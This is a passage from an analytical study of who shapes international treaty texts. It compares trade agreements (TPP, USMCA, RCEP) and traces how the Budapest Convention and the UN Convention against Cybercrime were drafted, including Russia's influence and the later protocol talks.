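The USMCA shows what happened to some of those clauses when American negotiators were present again. Trump had campaigned against the TPP, and his administration presented the USMCA as a new model for trade agreements. Alschner and Panford-Walsh compared it with 449 other agreements. The TPP was the most similar, at 57%, followed by the American agreements with Colombia, Peru and South Korea, at 43% each. NAFTA, which the USMCA replaced, came seventh, at 41%. The United States was a party to all ten of the closest agreements.

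The 57% is a Jaccard figure based on strings of five characters, so a common word such as "shall" can produce a match anywhere. It does not mean that 57% of the words match. The ranking is more informative than the percentage, and it is supported by a comparison of headings, which found TPP counterparts for 382 of the USMCA's 528 articles.

One reason for the continuity is that Congress set the objectives for both negotiations in the same 2015 law. But the new administration had different priorities. The Obama administration wanted to promote supply chains, which the TPP mentions 13 times and the USMCA once. Other governments also influenced the text. Canada preserved the NAFTA panels that review anti-dumping duties, although the United States had wanted to abolish the panels. Mentions of gender, a Canadian priority, rose from one to six.

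Intellectual property is the most useful comparison. In March 2018 Canada and Mexico signed the CPTPP with many of the disputed articles suspended. By the end of September they had accepted a USMCA that restored many of them, and Canada had agreed to extend copyright from 50 to 70 years. The wording had been available in both negotiations, but only the second included the United States, whose market Canada and Mexico depended on and whose president had threatened to leave NAFTA. Canada may have accepted these articles in exchange for something else, such as the panels, but that would also result from American bargaining power.

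### When several parties bring their own text

A template shapes an agreement less when the other side has one too. In *Is the European Union trade deal with Canada new or recycled?*, Allee, Elsig and Lugg compared the 2014 EU-Canada agreement with 49 that one or the other had signed earlier. On average, only about 7% of the new text matched any given earlier agreement, and no match exceeded 30%. Although the EU has by far the larger economy, Canada's agreements from the previous five years matched slightly more of the text (23% on average) than the EU's did (18%). More of the EU's wording carried over on particular subjects. For example, 79% of the purchasing chapter in its agreement with Singapore reappeared in the agreement with Canada.

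The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which 15 Asian and Pacific states signed in November 2020, is a harder test of market power. A New York Times headline called it "China-Led". *Drafting Investment Law* (Chaisse, Elsig and colleagues, 2022) compared RCEP's investment chapter with 38 trade agreements and 146 investment treaties that its members had signed since 2005, and found that no single country dominated the chapter. The study did not cover the other chapters.

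Among the trade agreements, the CPTPP was the closest match to the RCEP chapter, containing 42% of the chapter's words. China's trade agreements matched 9% on average, the lowest figure for any member. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which organised the talks and held most of them on its own premises, had the strongest influence through its earlier collective agreements. Its investment agreement with Hong Kong matched 41% of the chapter. Some Chinese wording entered through investment treaties, but ASEAN had already accepted most of it.

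(The percentages add up to more than 100 because several old agreements contain the same passages.)

Different articles followed different templates. The article on senior managers and boards of directors, which mainly helps companies that invest abroad, overlaps 87% with the CPTPP. The article on promoting investment overlaps 80% with ASEAN's agreement with Hong Kong and has no counterpart in the CPTPP. Chaisse and colleagues caution that China may have been satisfied with others' wording, or may have deferred to ASEAN for the time being, since the members left investor disputes for later talks.

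### Being first, having a text and having a market

| Agreement | Who started the process | Largest economy in the talks | Main source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Brunei, Chile, New Zealand, Singapore | United States | Earlier American agreements |
| CPTPP | The eleven remaining TPP states | Japan | The TPP, with 22 items suspended |
| USMCA | United States | United States | The TPP, then other American agreements |
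| EU–Canada | Both together | EU | Mostly new |
| RCEP investment chapter | ASEAN | China | The CPTPP and ASEAN's earlier agreements |

Starting the talks explains the least about a state's influence over the rules. The TPP's founders had little influence on its wording. ASEAN had a lot of influence on RCEP's, but it also had suitable texts, and its members were ten of the fifteen states. Being first to write a text that others already use matters more, as the popularity of familiar clauses suggests, but the state that wrote the earlier treaty may not be the one that starts the next talks. The negotiators of the UN Convention against Cybercrime also copied from an older treaty, the Budapest Convention.

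Market power without a suitable text also gave China little influence over the wording of RCEP. China had the largest economy, but it had put more effort into investment treaties than into trade agreements, and had few trade texts that other members wanted to copy. A ready text seems nearly necessary for influencing wording. It may be enough when the other side has no text of its own and little at stake, which would explain why small states copied one another so freely.

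Market power matters most for clauses that other states oppose. After the United States left the TPP, the eleven remaining states suspended many of the disputed articles on intellectual property, but Canada and Mexico accepted many of them again when they negotiated the USMCA with the United States. The second premise, that the draft survives negotiation, is therefore mostly true of technical wording and of clauses that the other states have accepted before. Whether a disputed clause survives depends on whether the state that wants it stays in the talks and on how much the others would lose by refusing.

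## Being first with a workable treaty: the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention is a treaty on computer crime that the Council of Europe, the European human-rights organisation, drafted between 1997 and 2001. Its official title is the Convention on Cybercrime, and 84 states had joined it by October 2026. The case supports the view that starting a process brings lasting influence, because governments still use the text 25 years later, but it is hard to tell whose influence it was.

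### A European committee with American drafters

The OECD moved first, beginning a study in 1983 of whether countries could harmonise their laws on computer crime. In 1986 it recommended a minimum list of abuses to prohibit. The Council of Europe extended that list and adopted two non-binding recommendations, one on offences in 1989 and one on police powers in 1995. Donald Piragoff, a Canadian negotiator, tells this history in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a 2022 edition of the treaty that includes its drafters' recollections.

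The idea of a binding treaty seems to have come from experts. Peter Csonka, a Council of Europe official, recalls that it took shape in the summer of 1996 over a drink in the garden of Henrik Kaspersen, a Dutch professor of computer law. That November the organisation's committee on crime problems decided to set up a group of experts. The committee relied partly on a report in which Kaspersen had concluded that a recommendation was not enough, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). Kaspersen joined the group as a scientific expert, soon became its chair and ran all its meetings. He came to represent the Dutch government only after the organisation had recruited him.

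The group started work in April 1997 with a mandate to draft a binding text on offences, investigative powers and jurisdiction. Ministers gave it until the end of 1999 and later added a year. Delegations from 41 member states attended the full meetings, as did non-members Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. The organisation had invited these non-members from the start because it wanted a treaty that would work outside Europe.

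Csonka writes that most of the legal debate took place in a smaller drafting group, before the full committee approved the results. Any country could volunteer to join, but few did. The 2022 edition lists 22 national members from ten countries, besides the Dutch chair. Six were American, four Japanese and two Canadian, so more than half came from countries outside the organisation. None was Russian. The list probably covers everyone who served over three years, so it overstates how many attended at any one time, but no other country sent as many people as the United States.

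The Americans also brought objections from home. The US Justice Department met regularly with companies and campaign groups, and with other parts of the government in meetings that eventually had about 80 invitees. Many critics feared that the article on hacking tools would criminalise academic research and legitimate security testing. The negotiators thought the draft article already protected such work, but reworded it to stress that it covered only limited conduct. Betty Shave, one of the American negotiators, says other American requests failed.

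The list of drafters is harder to dispute than these recollections, which may overstate both the harmony of the talks and the American role. They come from a volume that celebrates the treaty, and three of its seven contributors were American officials.

### Offences, powers and cooperation

In 1995 another American negotiator, Martha Stansell-Gamm, asked a group of investigators from a European capital whether their law would let them follow a hacker's trail into one of their universities if she called for help. They conferred for some minutes and said they had no idea, but would do it anyway.

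The convention removes that uncertainty in three steps. Each party must first make nine kinds of conduct a crime:

- illegal access to computers, illegal interception, and interference with data or with systems
- misuse of devices, such as selling a program designed for break-ins
- computer-related forgery and fraud
- offences related to child pornography and to copyright

Each party must also give its police powers such as ordering a company to preserve data, searching computers and intercepting communications. It must use these powers on behalf of other parties too.

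Suppose a hacker in one country breaks into a hospital in a second country through a server in a third. The convention requires all three countries to treat the break-in as a crime. Police in the hospital's country can call a contact point in the third country, which must be available day and night, and ask it to preserve the server's records. Those records show where the attack came from, and the police can then ask the hacker's country for evidence or extradition. The same powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence. Shave mentions a foreign request for help with a murder case in which the suspect had researched the bizarre method online, on servers in the United States.

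The drafters left room for different legal systems. A party may limit the offence of illegal access to cases where the intruder bypassed security measures or had a dishonest purpose. It may also treat damage to data as a crime only if the harm is serious. This flexibility made the treaty easier to join but its rules somewhat less uniform.

### Hate speech and American membership

Many negotiators wanted the convention to ban hate speech online. Shave recalls that some European countries argued for leaving the ban to a later protocol, because it would probably have kept the United States from joining, for constitutional reasons. They wanted the United States to join because so much of the world's data was under its jurisdiction. The ban became a separate, optional protocol on racist and xenophobic acts, which opened for signature in January 2003.

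In the terms of the setter model, the United States had a better outside option than the others. If the talks had failed, American police would have lost some help from abroad, but European police would have lost a way to get evidence they could find nowhere else, so the American delegation didn't have to win the argument. Both accounts of the episode come from American officials, but Shave credits Europeans with the proposal to postpone, which she would be unlikely to do if she were exaggerating her own side's influence. Without the United States, the convention itself would probably have contained a ban on hate speech. This is the clearest difference that any single state made to its content.

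The supporters of the ban at least got a protocol. One delegate argued passionately for regulating encryption but got nothing, because the others saw no sign of consensus, even in the future.

### Article 32 and the Moscow meeting

Police often need data stored on a computer abroad, even when the suspect, the victim and the crime are all in their own country. Asking the other government for help takes time. The Council of Europe said in its 1995 recommendation that an agreement was urgently needed on when police may search such computers directly.

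Canada supplied the options in a 1997 paper that Piragoff and a colleague, Larissa Easson, wrote for both the expert committee and the G8 (the G7 countries and Russia). Some of the same officials sat in both groups, and the organisers began to schedule the meetings back to back. In October 1999, G8 ministers meeting in Moscow adopted the *Principles on Transborder Access to Stored Computer Data*. Under the last principle, police need no permission from another state to read data that is open to the public, or to obtain data with the lawful and voluntary consent of someone entitled to disclose it.

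Article 32 of the convention has the same two exceptions as the G8 text. The clause on public data has 16 words, and only seven of them are in a run of five or more words that also appears in the G8 text. Text reuse is therefore 44%, but the two clauses mean the same thing, so the measure misses more than half of the borrowing in this clause.

Under the G8 text, the searching state was also supposed to consider notifying the other state. The Council of Europe's *Transborder access and jurisdiction* (2012) notes that the convention's drafters omitted that sentence. They could not agree on anything broader than the two exceptions and left the rest for later.

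Canada produced the earliest known paper behind Article 32, but the Council of Europe had asked for such a rule two years earlier, and the G8 governments approved its substance in Moscow before the convention was finished. The G8 also settled on the same design for the 24-hour contact points. Without the Council of Europe's talks, a treaty that grew out of the G8 would probably have had similar clauses on both subjects.

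### Why Russia never signed

Russia was a member of the Council of Europe until March 2022. It took part in the full meetings from 1997 to 2001 and had approved the Moscow principles as a member of the G8, but it never signed the convention. According to an October 2025 article on the legal website Just Security, the Russian foreign ministry campaigned against the treaty from 2004, arguing that Article 32 threatened national sovereignty.

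According to the article, Russia rejected the convention because most parties disagreed with its view that each state should control the information its citizens see, and because it had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime. This is a critic's inference about motives, but a principled objection to Article 32 is hard to reconcile with what Russian ministers accepted in Moscow. The worry about sovereignty did have some basis. In 2012 the Council of Europe's own committee found that police in many countries were accessing computers abroad in ways that went beyond Article 32. Because those police were already exceeding the treaty, rejecting it did not protect Russia from them.

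Russia also had an alternative treaty on computer crime, which it and eleven other former Soviet states signed in Minsk in June 2001, five months before the Budapest Convention opened for signature. The Budapest Convention was therefore not strictly the first treaty on the subject. But six of the twelve Minsk signatories (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Ukraine) have since joined the Budapest Convention, so signing first gave Russia little lasting influence even among its neighbours.

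### The objection from states that were absent

States that had no part in the drafting could only accept or reject the text. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report in *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) that many in the Global South see the convention as European "in name and spirit" and as unrepresentative. India and China have not joined, and Brazil stayed out for two decades.

The complaint accurately describes who was present. Of the 45 delegations, 41 came from the organisation's members, and none from Latin America or South Asia. Piragoff answers that the treaty was truly international, since UN meetings and expert workshops in Asia had discussed the same problems. But attending a workshop does not necessarily give a government any say over a treaty.

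Absence from the drafting turned out to be a weaker obstacle to joining than the complaint suggests. Brazil joined in late 2022 without any change to the text. By then the practical benefits probably mattered more, since members get faster help with evidence held in the United States and a seat on the committee that looks after the treaty. India instead signed the rival UN convention that Russia had proposed, in September 2026, according to the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

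Taking part in the talks also did not guarantee that a state would join. South Africa helped to negotiate the convention and signed it, but in mid-2026 the Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* still listed it and Ireland among the countries yet to join. Of the 45 states that negotiated the text, 42 are now parties, and the other 42 parties had no delegation in the talks.

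### How membership grew

The convention entered into force in July 2004, and its membership has grown steadily since. The figures below combine the lists in the Council of Europe's *Milestones* with the latest entries under *Convention on Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

| Date | Parties | Joined since the previous date | Of these, from outside the Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
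| End of 2005 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| End of 2010 | 30 | 19 | 1 |
| End of 2015 | 47 | 17 | 7 |
| End of 2021 | 66 | 19 | 13 |
| October 2026 | 84 | 18 | 18 |

The United States ratified the convention in 2006, the first country outside the Council of Europe to do so. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, followed by Seychelles in September and Kazakhstan in October.

Just Security reports a surge in membership of the Budapest Convention since 2022 and attributes it partly to the attention that the UN negotiations brought. The overall pace has hardly changed since 2006, at three to four new parties a year. Among countries outside the Council of Europe, though, it rose from about two a year in 2016–2021 to nearly four since 2022. The UN talks may explain part of that rise, but so may the Council's training office in Bucharest, which had been helping governments draft their laws since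 2014.

A government outside the Council of Europe can join only by invitation. It must write to the organisation's secretary general, the existing parties have to agree, and the invitation expires after some years. The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) adds that applicants will need to show a clear commitment to human rights and the rule of law. Control over entry keeps the parties fairly like-minded and so more willing to share evidence, but it also gives some support to the criticism that the treaty is a club.

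The convention's influence extends beyond its members. According to the Council of Europe, 134 states had criminalised computer offences in line with it by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. That count comes from the organisation that promotes the treaty, and many of these states would have banned hacking in some form anyway. The convention's contribution was probably the definitions, which matter when one country has to recognise another's crime. The UN convention also copied most of the Budapest Convention's provisions.

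### Who decides what the treaty means

The drafters wrote a detailed explanatory report on the treaty, but its opening lines state that it is not an authoritative interpretation. National parliaments and courts settle much of the treaty's meaning, because each party writes the offences into its own law and need not copy the definitions word for word.

The parties interpret the treaty together through the Cybercrime Convention Committee, in which each has a seat. Since 2013 the committee has adopted guidance notes that apply the old wording to new problems, including botnets (networks of hijacked computers), with notes on election interference in 2019 and ransomware in 2022. The treaty's offences from 2001, such as illegal access and interference with data, cover locking a hospital's files and demanding money, so the parties did not have to amend it. The notes are not binding by themselves,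 but they carry some weight under the Vienna Convention as evidence of what the parties agree on.

Some of the original drafters have stayed involved. Pedro Verdelho, a Portuguese prosecutor who sat in the drafting group, chaired the November 2025 meeting, which 75 parties attended, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 33rd Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2025). He and Shave also served in the small group that re-examined Article 32 in 2012. Erik Planken, a Dutch official, chaired the talks on a further protocol in 2018. Because they have stayed involved, these officials can keep the convention's meaning close to what they first intended, but they have to persuade a much larger membership.

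Article 32 is a good test of how far they can go. The 2012 group wanted the committee to consider a protocol on wider access to data abroad. By December 2013, according to its report to the Council of Europe, the group had concluded that it needed more talks with data-protection authorities, companies and campaigners, and it feared that recent reports of mass surveillance could damage the negotiations. The committee settled for a guidance note on Article 32.

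New tools came only with the Second Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022. It lets authorities request some data directly from service providers in other countries and speeds up disclosure in emergencies. Verdelho remembers quick agreement on most issues in the 1990s but found the protocol talks painful at times, with more states involved and harder questions about human rights. By April 2026, 52 countries had signed the protocol, but only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica had ratified it, one short of the five needed for it to enter into force. The committee has made bringing it into force a priority for 2026 and 2027. A larger membership has made the 2001 text more influential but also harder to extend.

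### What a single state can claim

The Council of Europe has the strongest claim to lasting influence. It turned its own recommendations into a binding text, chose the participants, and still runs the secretariat and the training office. Its influence is very large if the alternative was no treaty at all, but smaller if the alternative was a G8 treaty, since many of the same officials would have brought the same ideas.

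The Netherlands had Kaspersen as chair, but none of the drafters' accounts identifies a clause that the Dutch government wanted and others resisted. Canada's paper on cross-border access is some evidence of Canadian influence. Hungary had nobody in the drafting group. The treaty is named after Budapest because Csonka suggested the city for the signing ceremony and the Hungarian government agreed to host it.

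The United States can claim more influence over the convention than any other state, for keeping out a ban on hate speech, narrowing the offence on hacking tools and playing a large part in the daily drafting. Its share was still modest, because the main provisions came from the two European recommendations. It had this influence without proposing the treaty, chairing the talks or belonging to the Council of Europe. As in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, it joined a process that others had started, but here it brought experienced prosecutors and control over data that the others needed.

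## Proposing a treaty without controlling it: the UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia took part in drafting the Budapest Convention, refused to sign it, and then spent more than a decade asking the United Nations for a treaty to replace it. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime, and Russia was among the first states to sign it in Hanoi ten months later. But the treaty omits most of the crimes Russia wanted to add, and its core provisions come from the Budapest Convention.

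### Nine years to win a vote

Russia wanted more than help in catching hackers. Just Security traces its campaign to a doctrine on "information security" that Vladimir Putin approved in September 2000, which held that the state should also control the information that reaches its citizens. Russian diplomats therefore came to avoid the word "cybercrime" and spoke instead of using information and communications technology (ICT) for criminal purposes, a phrase that can cover almost any offence committed with a phone or computer.

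In April 2010 Russia lobbied for a treaty at a UN crime congress in Salvador, Brazil. In *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026) write that Western governments preferred training and practical help to years of talks about a second treaty. The compromise was an expert group, which met seven times between 2011 and 2021 and never agreed that a UN treaty was necessary.

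Meanwhile Russia prepared a draft treaty. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an explainer from the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, dates the first version to July 2016, when Russia's security service, the FSB, presented it to a forum of intelligence chiefs in St Petersburg. Its title included "cybercrime", a word Russia later opposed. In October 2017 Russia sent the UN a version that even covered administrative offences.

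Russia then bypassed the expert group and, in December 2019, proposed a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations, with eight co-sponsors including China, North Korea and Venezuela. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* reports 79 votes in favour and 60 against, with 30 abstentions. The resolution needed only a simple majority of yes and no votes, so it passed with 57% of those votes and the support of 41% of the UN's members. The United States, Canada, Britain, Japan and the EU's member states voted against.

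Russia, which had proposed the treaty, submitted a new draft in July 2021, hoping that the negotiating committee would work from it. The committee, chaired by Algeria's ambassador Faouzia Boumaiza-Mebarki, published its own drafts instead, so Russia never led the drafting. The committee opened its first session in New York in early 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and held eight formal sessions before agreeing on a text in August 2024.

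### What happened to the Russian draft

Meduza lists eleven kinds of offence that were in Russia's 2021 draft but not in the final treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Russia's later proposals for an additional protocol, which include seven of these offences. A Russian diplomat gave a similar list in a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026).

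| Offence struck from Russia's 2021 draft | Named in Russia's 2026 protocol proposals? |
|---|---|
| Terrorism | Yes |
| Extremism | Yes |
| Drug trafficking | Yes |
| Arms trafficking | Yes |
| Rehabilitating Nazism or justifying genocide | Yes |
| Inducing suicide | Yes |
| Drawing minors into dangerous unlawful acts | Yes |
| Inciting subversive or armed activity | No |
| Misleading users with digital information | No |
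| Distributing counterfeit medicines | No |
| Infringing copyright | No |

The treaty criminalises eleven kinds of conduct, eight of which match offences in the Budapest Convention. The other three are grooming children for sexual offences, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds of crime. Russia's draft also covered ordinary hacking, but any other initiator would have included that. Russia lost on nearly all the contested clauses. In a statement to the final session, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the text left out articles it had proposed throughout the talks on the most dangerous crimes.

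Copyright is an exception to the pattern, because the Budapest Convention criminalizes some infringement. It is the only item on the list that a Western government could easily have asked for.

### Illegal access in the two treaties

The Council of Europe found that 22 articles of the UN treaty largely reproduce the Budapest Convention: eight on offences, eight on police powers and six on cooperation over electronic evidence. The ban on hacking into a computer is typical of these articles. The Council considered much of the rest of the treaty to be adapted from earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption. It has an interest in showing that its own treaty is still relevant, but it published a table of the two texts side by side, so readers can easily check its claim about the overlap.

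| Element | Budapest Convention, Article 2 | UN convention, Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Access "to the whole or any part of a computer system" | The same, for an "information and communications technology system" |
| Conditions | The act is intentional and "without right" | The same |
| Limits a state may add: security | The intruder infringed security measures | The same |
| Limits a state may add: purpose | Intent to obtain "computer data" or "other dishonest intent" | Intent to obtain "electronic data" or "other dishonest or criminal intent" |
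| Limits a state may add: network | The system is connected to another system | The same |

The main sentence of the UN article has 43 words, and 33 consecutive words (77%) also appear in the Budapest Convention. Most of the words that differ are a different term for a computer system.

Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The Final Call*, a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), worry about that change of name. ICT can include radio, television and satellites, so they see the term as an indirect way to bring in offences involving social media posts and private messages. But they point out that delegates took the Budapest definition of a computer system and applied the new term to it. Under that definition, a device has to process data automatically by means of a program, so the new term probably adds little for now. It could matter more if a later protocol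 attached new offences to it.

Even the optional limits were useful to states that had no part in writing them. Azerbaijan, one of the first countries to ratify, used Article 7 to restrict the crime to intruders who infringe security measures with a dishonest or criminal purpose, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

### The safeguards Iran tried to delete

In the last hours of the talks, Iran asked the committee to vote on removing several provisions. Three of them mattered most for human rights:

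- Article 6(2) says that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of rights such as freedom of expression.
- Article 24 requires states to put conditions on police powers, such as independent review and limits on their duration.
- Article 40(22) lets a state refuse help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for, among other things, their religion or political opinions.

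All the votes failed. Meduza reports that Russia and Syria sided with Iran, and that more than 100 countries voted against the changes to Articles 6 and 24. Walker and Oliveira trace Article 6(2) to a proposal by Canada, which had voted against opening the talks, and Article 40(22) to a proposal by New Zealand.

These provisions go further than those in the UN's earlier treaties on organised crime and corruption. The Council of Europe says that without them the talks would have failed or states would have had to narrow the treaty considerably. Article 24 also goes beyond its Budapest counterpart by expressly applying its conditions when police gather evidence for another country.

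But Article 24 leaves each state to set the conditions in its own law. Digital Watch's *The Budapest Convention vs the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* quotes both treaties' provisions, and only the Budapest one names particular human-rights treaties that the parties' laws must respect. Costa Rica wanted states to be able to refuse cooperation over political offences in general, but the treaty doesn't allow this. It also doesn't require regular reviews of whether states comply.

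### What Russia obtained

Russia got its choice of forum when the UN adopted its first binding treaty on computer crime in 2024. But Russia wanted to replace the Budapest Convention, and the two treaties now operate side by side. Of the 72 signatories in Hanoi, 32 already belonged to the older treaty, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*.

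Russia also got wording it wanted into part of the title. The first half calls the treaty a convention against cybercrime, and the much longer second half refers to crimes committed by means of ICT systems. Russia still objects to the first half and plans to say so formally when it ratifies.

The rules on electronic evidence look like a larger gain for Russia, but a UN treaty proposed by another state would probably have contained similar ones. States must help one another collect evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Meduza suggests that this could count as a diplomatic win for Moscow. The rule is narrower than the Budapest Convention's, however, which already lets parties request electronic evidence of any crime. Walker and Oliveira report that most governments wanted broad evidence-sharing from early on, while Canada, New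 Zealand and a few others tried to limit it.

The protocol is Russia's clearest gain against resistance. The committee's chair first proposed starting talks on additional offences one year after the treaty entered into force, and Ecuador, Liechtenstein, South Africa and Vanuatu thought even that was premature. The General Assembly instead told the committee to start two years after the treaty's adoption, whether or not the treaty was in force.

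### The objection from rights groups

Just Security and Pavlova and colleagues conclude that Russia failed to get the treaty it wanted. Rights groups still told governments to reject the resulting text. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) accepts that democracies removed the problematic crimes but calls the result deeply flawed.

They mainly argue that the power to collect evidence matters more than the list of offences. The Atlantic Council gives an example from Russia, where displaying a rainbow flag can count as showing an extremist symbol. A first conviction carries up to 15 days in detention, but a repeat offence carries up to four years, which makes it a "serious crime" under the treaty. Russian police could then ask another member for the suspect's account details and messages.

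The other country could refuse under Article 40(22), or because the request conflicts with its own law or essential interests, and a democratic government probably would. These safeguards protect people much less when both governments want to prosecute the same kind of person.

Critics also object to the domestic powers the treaty requires. Each member must be able to compel service providers to record communications in real time, and may order them to keep this secret. The International Chamber of Commerce warned that governments could force people with technical knowledge to break security systems or hand over encryption keys.

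Walker and Oliveira point out that the wording on real-time collection and interception comes from the Budapest Convention. The powers that rights groups fear are therefore largely European in origin, but the UN treaty changes who can use them. Existing parties to the Budapest Convention can keep a government out, whereas the UN treaty is open to all UN members. Russia had little influence on these clauses, but by starting the process it helped make them available to governments that the Council of Europe might never have invited.

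### Ninety-six signatures and three ratifications

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) counted 96 signatories in early December 2026. In May, Pavlova and colleagues wrote that momentum was slowing and named India, Indonesia, Mexico, Germany, Japan and Canada among the countries holding back. Four of those six signed between June and September. The United States has not signed. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day for signing, though states can still accede after that.

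Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The Budapest Convention also gained parties slowly in its first years, so the low number is weak evidence of failure. The absence of the United States is a more serious problem, because American companies store much of the data that foreign police want.

Russia has not ratified the convention. A senior Russian senator told the state news agency TASS in April 2026 that he expected ratification by the end of the year, and Meduza reported in August that the government would attach reservations, whose content was still unknown. Russia may choose to exclude the clause that lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice. According to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*, other states might use that clause against Russia. All three countries that have ratified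 the convention opted out of the clause.

Qatar went further and rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images as contrary to Islamic law and Qatari social values. Reservations like this weaken the text for everyone, including the states whose positions prevailed in the committee.

### The second attempt, through a protocol

The committee is due to open the protocol talks in Vienna on 18 January 2027, with a second session in New York in 2028. Russia's proposals include a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that use ICT and cause substantial harm. This clause could bring back the four struck offences that Russia has not named. The Russian Embassy in Bangladesh had published a document saying that the protocol would probably contain only new offences. Anjum and Abdalla report that Russia now also wants wider powers for electronic surveillance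 and undercover operations online.

China has asked for offences covering online gambling and the deliberate spread of false information with AI. It also wants companies that supply advertising, payment or technical services to be potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using those services. Brazil is concerned with online violence against women and children, which is harder for Western governments to dismiss.

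The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want states to show a gap exists before adding any offence. The United States called the talks premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

In January 2026 the committee failed to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee the treaty, mainly because of a dispute over the role of non-governmental groups. GI-TOC expected the protocol discussions to wait until states settle those rules. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo think Russia is unlikely to find enough support for the offences it proposes, but they add that Western governments would have to engage forcefully to stop them.

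### Twenty-eight years of asking for a cybersecurity treaty

Russia's UN campaign on security, which concerns what states may do to one another's computers, has run longer than its campaign on cybercrime. Pavlova and colleagues date Russia's first proposal for an "information security" treaty to 1998. It circulated further texts with China in 2011, with the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2015, and with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria in 2023.

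The proposals aimed to restrict online content that could threaten a government's stability, and to give states more control over technology companies and the running of the internet. Russia also wanted to ban "unsubstantiated" accusations of cyberattacks, especially as grounds for sanctions. Pavlova and colleagues suspect that Russia hoped to restrain American cyber weapons while ignoring the limits itself. Most UN members answered that existing international law already applied, and that states needed time to develop norms before making any of them binding.

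Russia proposed a group of government experts, intending it to lead to treaty negotiations. The group first met in 2004 and 2005, worked by consensus, and ended in deadlock.

The United States changed the direction of the second group, which met from 2009 to 2011, by joining Russia in proposing voluntary norms of responsible behaviour and measures to build confidence between governments. In reports from 2013 and 2015, later groups expanded these norms and agreed in principle that international law applies in cyberspace. Russia accepted these reports but kept arguing that voluntary norms were not enough.

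An open-ended working group, open to all UN members, later continued the work. It also kept to voluntary norms. In its last round, China had a paragraph on states' responsibility for hackers acting on their behalf removed from the final report.

The latest forum, the Global Mechanism, is permanent. It held a two-day organisational session in March 2026, with its regular work scheduled to start in July. Russia and France had put forward competing resolutions on what it should look like, and most states voted for both, even though the two contradicted each other in places. At the March session Russia tried to reopen settled points and to complicate the appointment of officials to lead the working groups, but the chair appointed them on her own authority.

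After 28 years, Russia has a permanent forum where it can ask for a treaty, but it has not obtained one. It may still get negotiations. Pavlova and colleagues think Russia could win the simple majority needed to open them, and in 2023 Russian diplomats predicted that the topic would follow the same path as the cybercrime treaty.

### Why the proposer lost control

Delegates in the cybercrime talks had a tested alternative to the Russian draft in the Budapest Convention, whose definitions police in member countries already used. In the terms of the setter model, Russia's opponents had the better outside option, so they could insist on safeguards.

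The committee could also change any part of the text. Where consensus failed, a proposal needed two thirds of the votes, according to Walker and Oliveira. In 2019, 79 states had backed Russia's proposal to open the talks and 60 had opposed it. Two thirds of those 139 votes is 93, so Russia's supporters would have been too few to force through the offences it wanted. The opponents had more than a third of the votes, so they could block a text they disliked, but they needed many other states to pass one of their own. This helps to explain why both sides accepted a double title and a promise of further talks.

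Russia's support shrank once the subject changed from procedure to content. More than 100 states voted to keep the safeguards in Articles 6 and 24, so at least 40 that had not opposed the talks in 2019 sided against Russia and Iran. Many developing countries had supported a UN treaty because they wanted help with investigations and a text they had negotiated themselves, and they could get both without the offences on extremism.

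The opponents could not have done this if they had boycotted the committee. Pavlova and colleagues regret that by joining, the opponents legitimised the process and weakened their own case for the Budapest Convention as the main global framework. They also attribute part of the final compromise to exhaustion, especially in small delegations whose few experts had to cover two sets of UN talks. But Canada and New Zealand could hardly have written safeguards into the treaty from outside. A boycott would probably have produced a text closer to Russia's, but less useful to police because the states with most of the data would have been missing.

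The American decision to join also mattered in the security talks, which produced a voluntary framework instead of the treaty Russia wanted. But the American delegation only observed the January 2026 session on the cybercrime treaty. If other opponents also only observe the protocol talks, Russia will face the same rival text with fewer governments there to defend it.

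## Choosing the experts: NATO's cyber defence centre and the Tallinn Manual

Russia needed a vote in the General Assembly to open its treaty talks, and other governments then rewrote its draft. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia avoided both problems by inviting lawyers instead of governments. About twenty experts wrote down the rules of international law that they believed already applied to cyber operations, such as hacking or sabotage by computer. Their book, the Tallinn Manual, is now a standard reference for government lawyers, although no state has signed it or is obliged to follow it.

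### Who convened the experts

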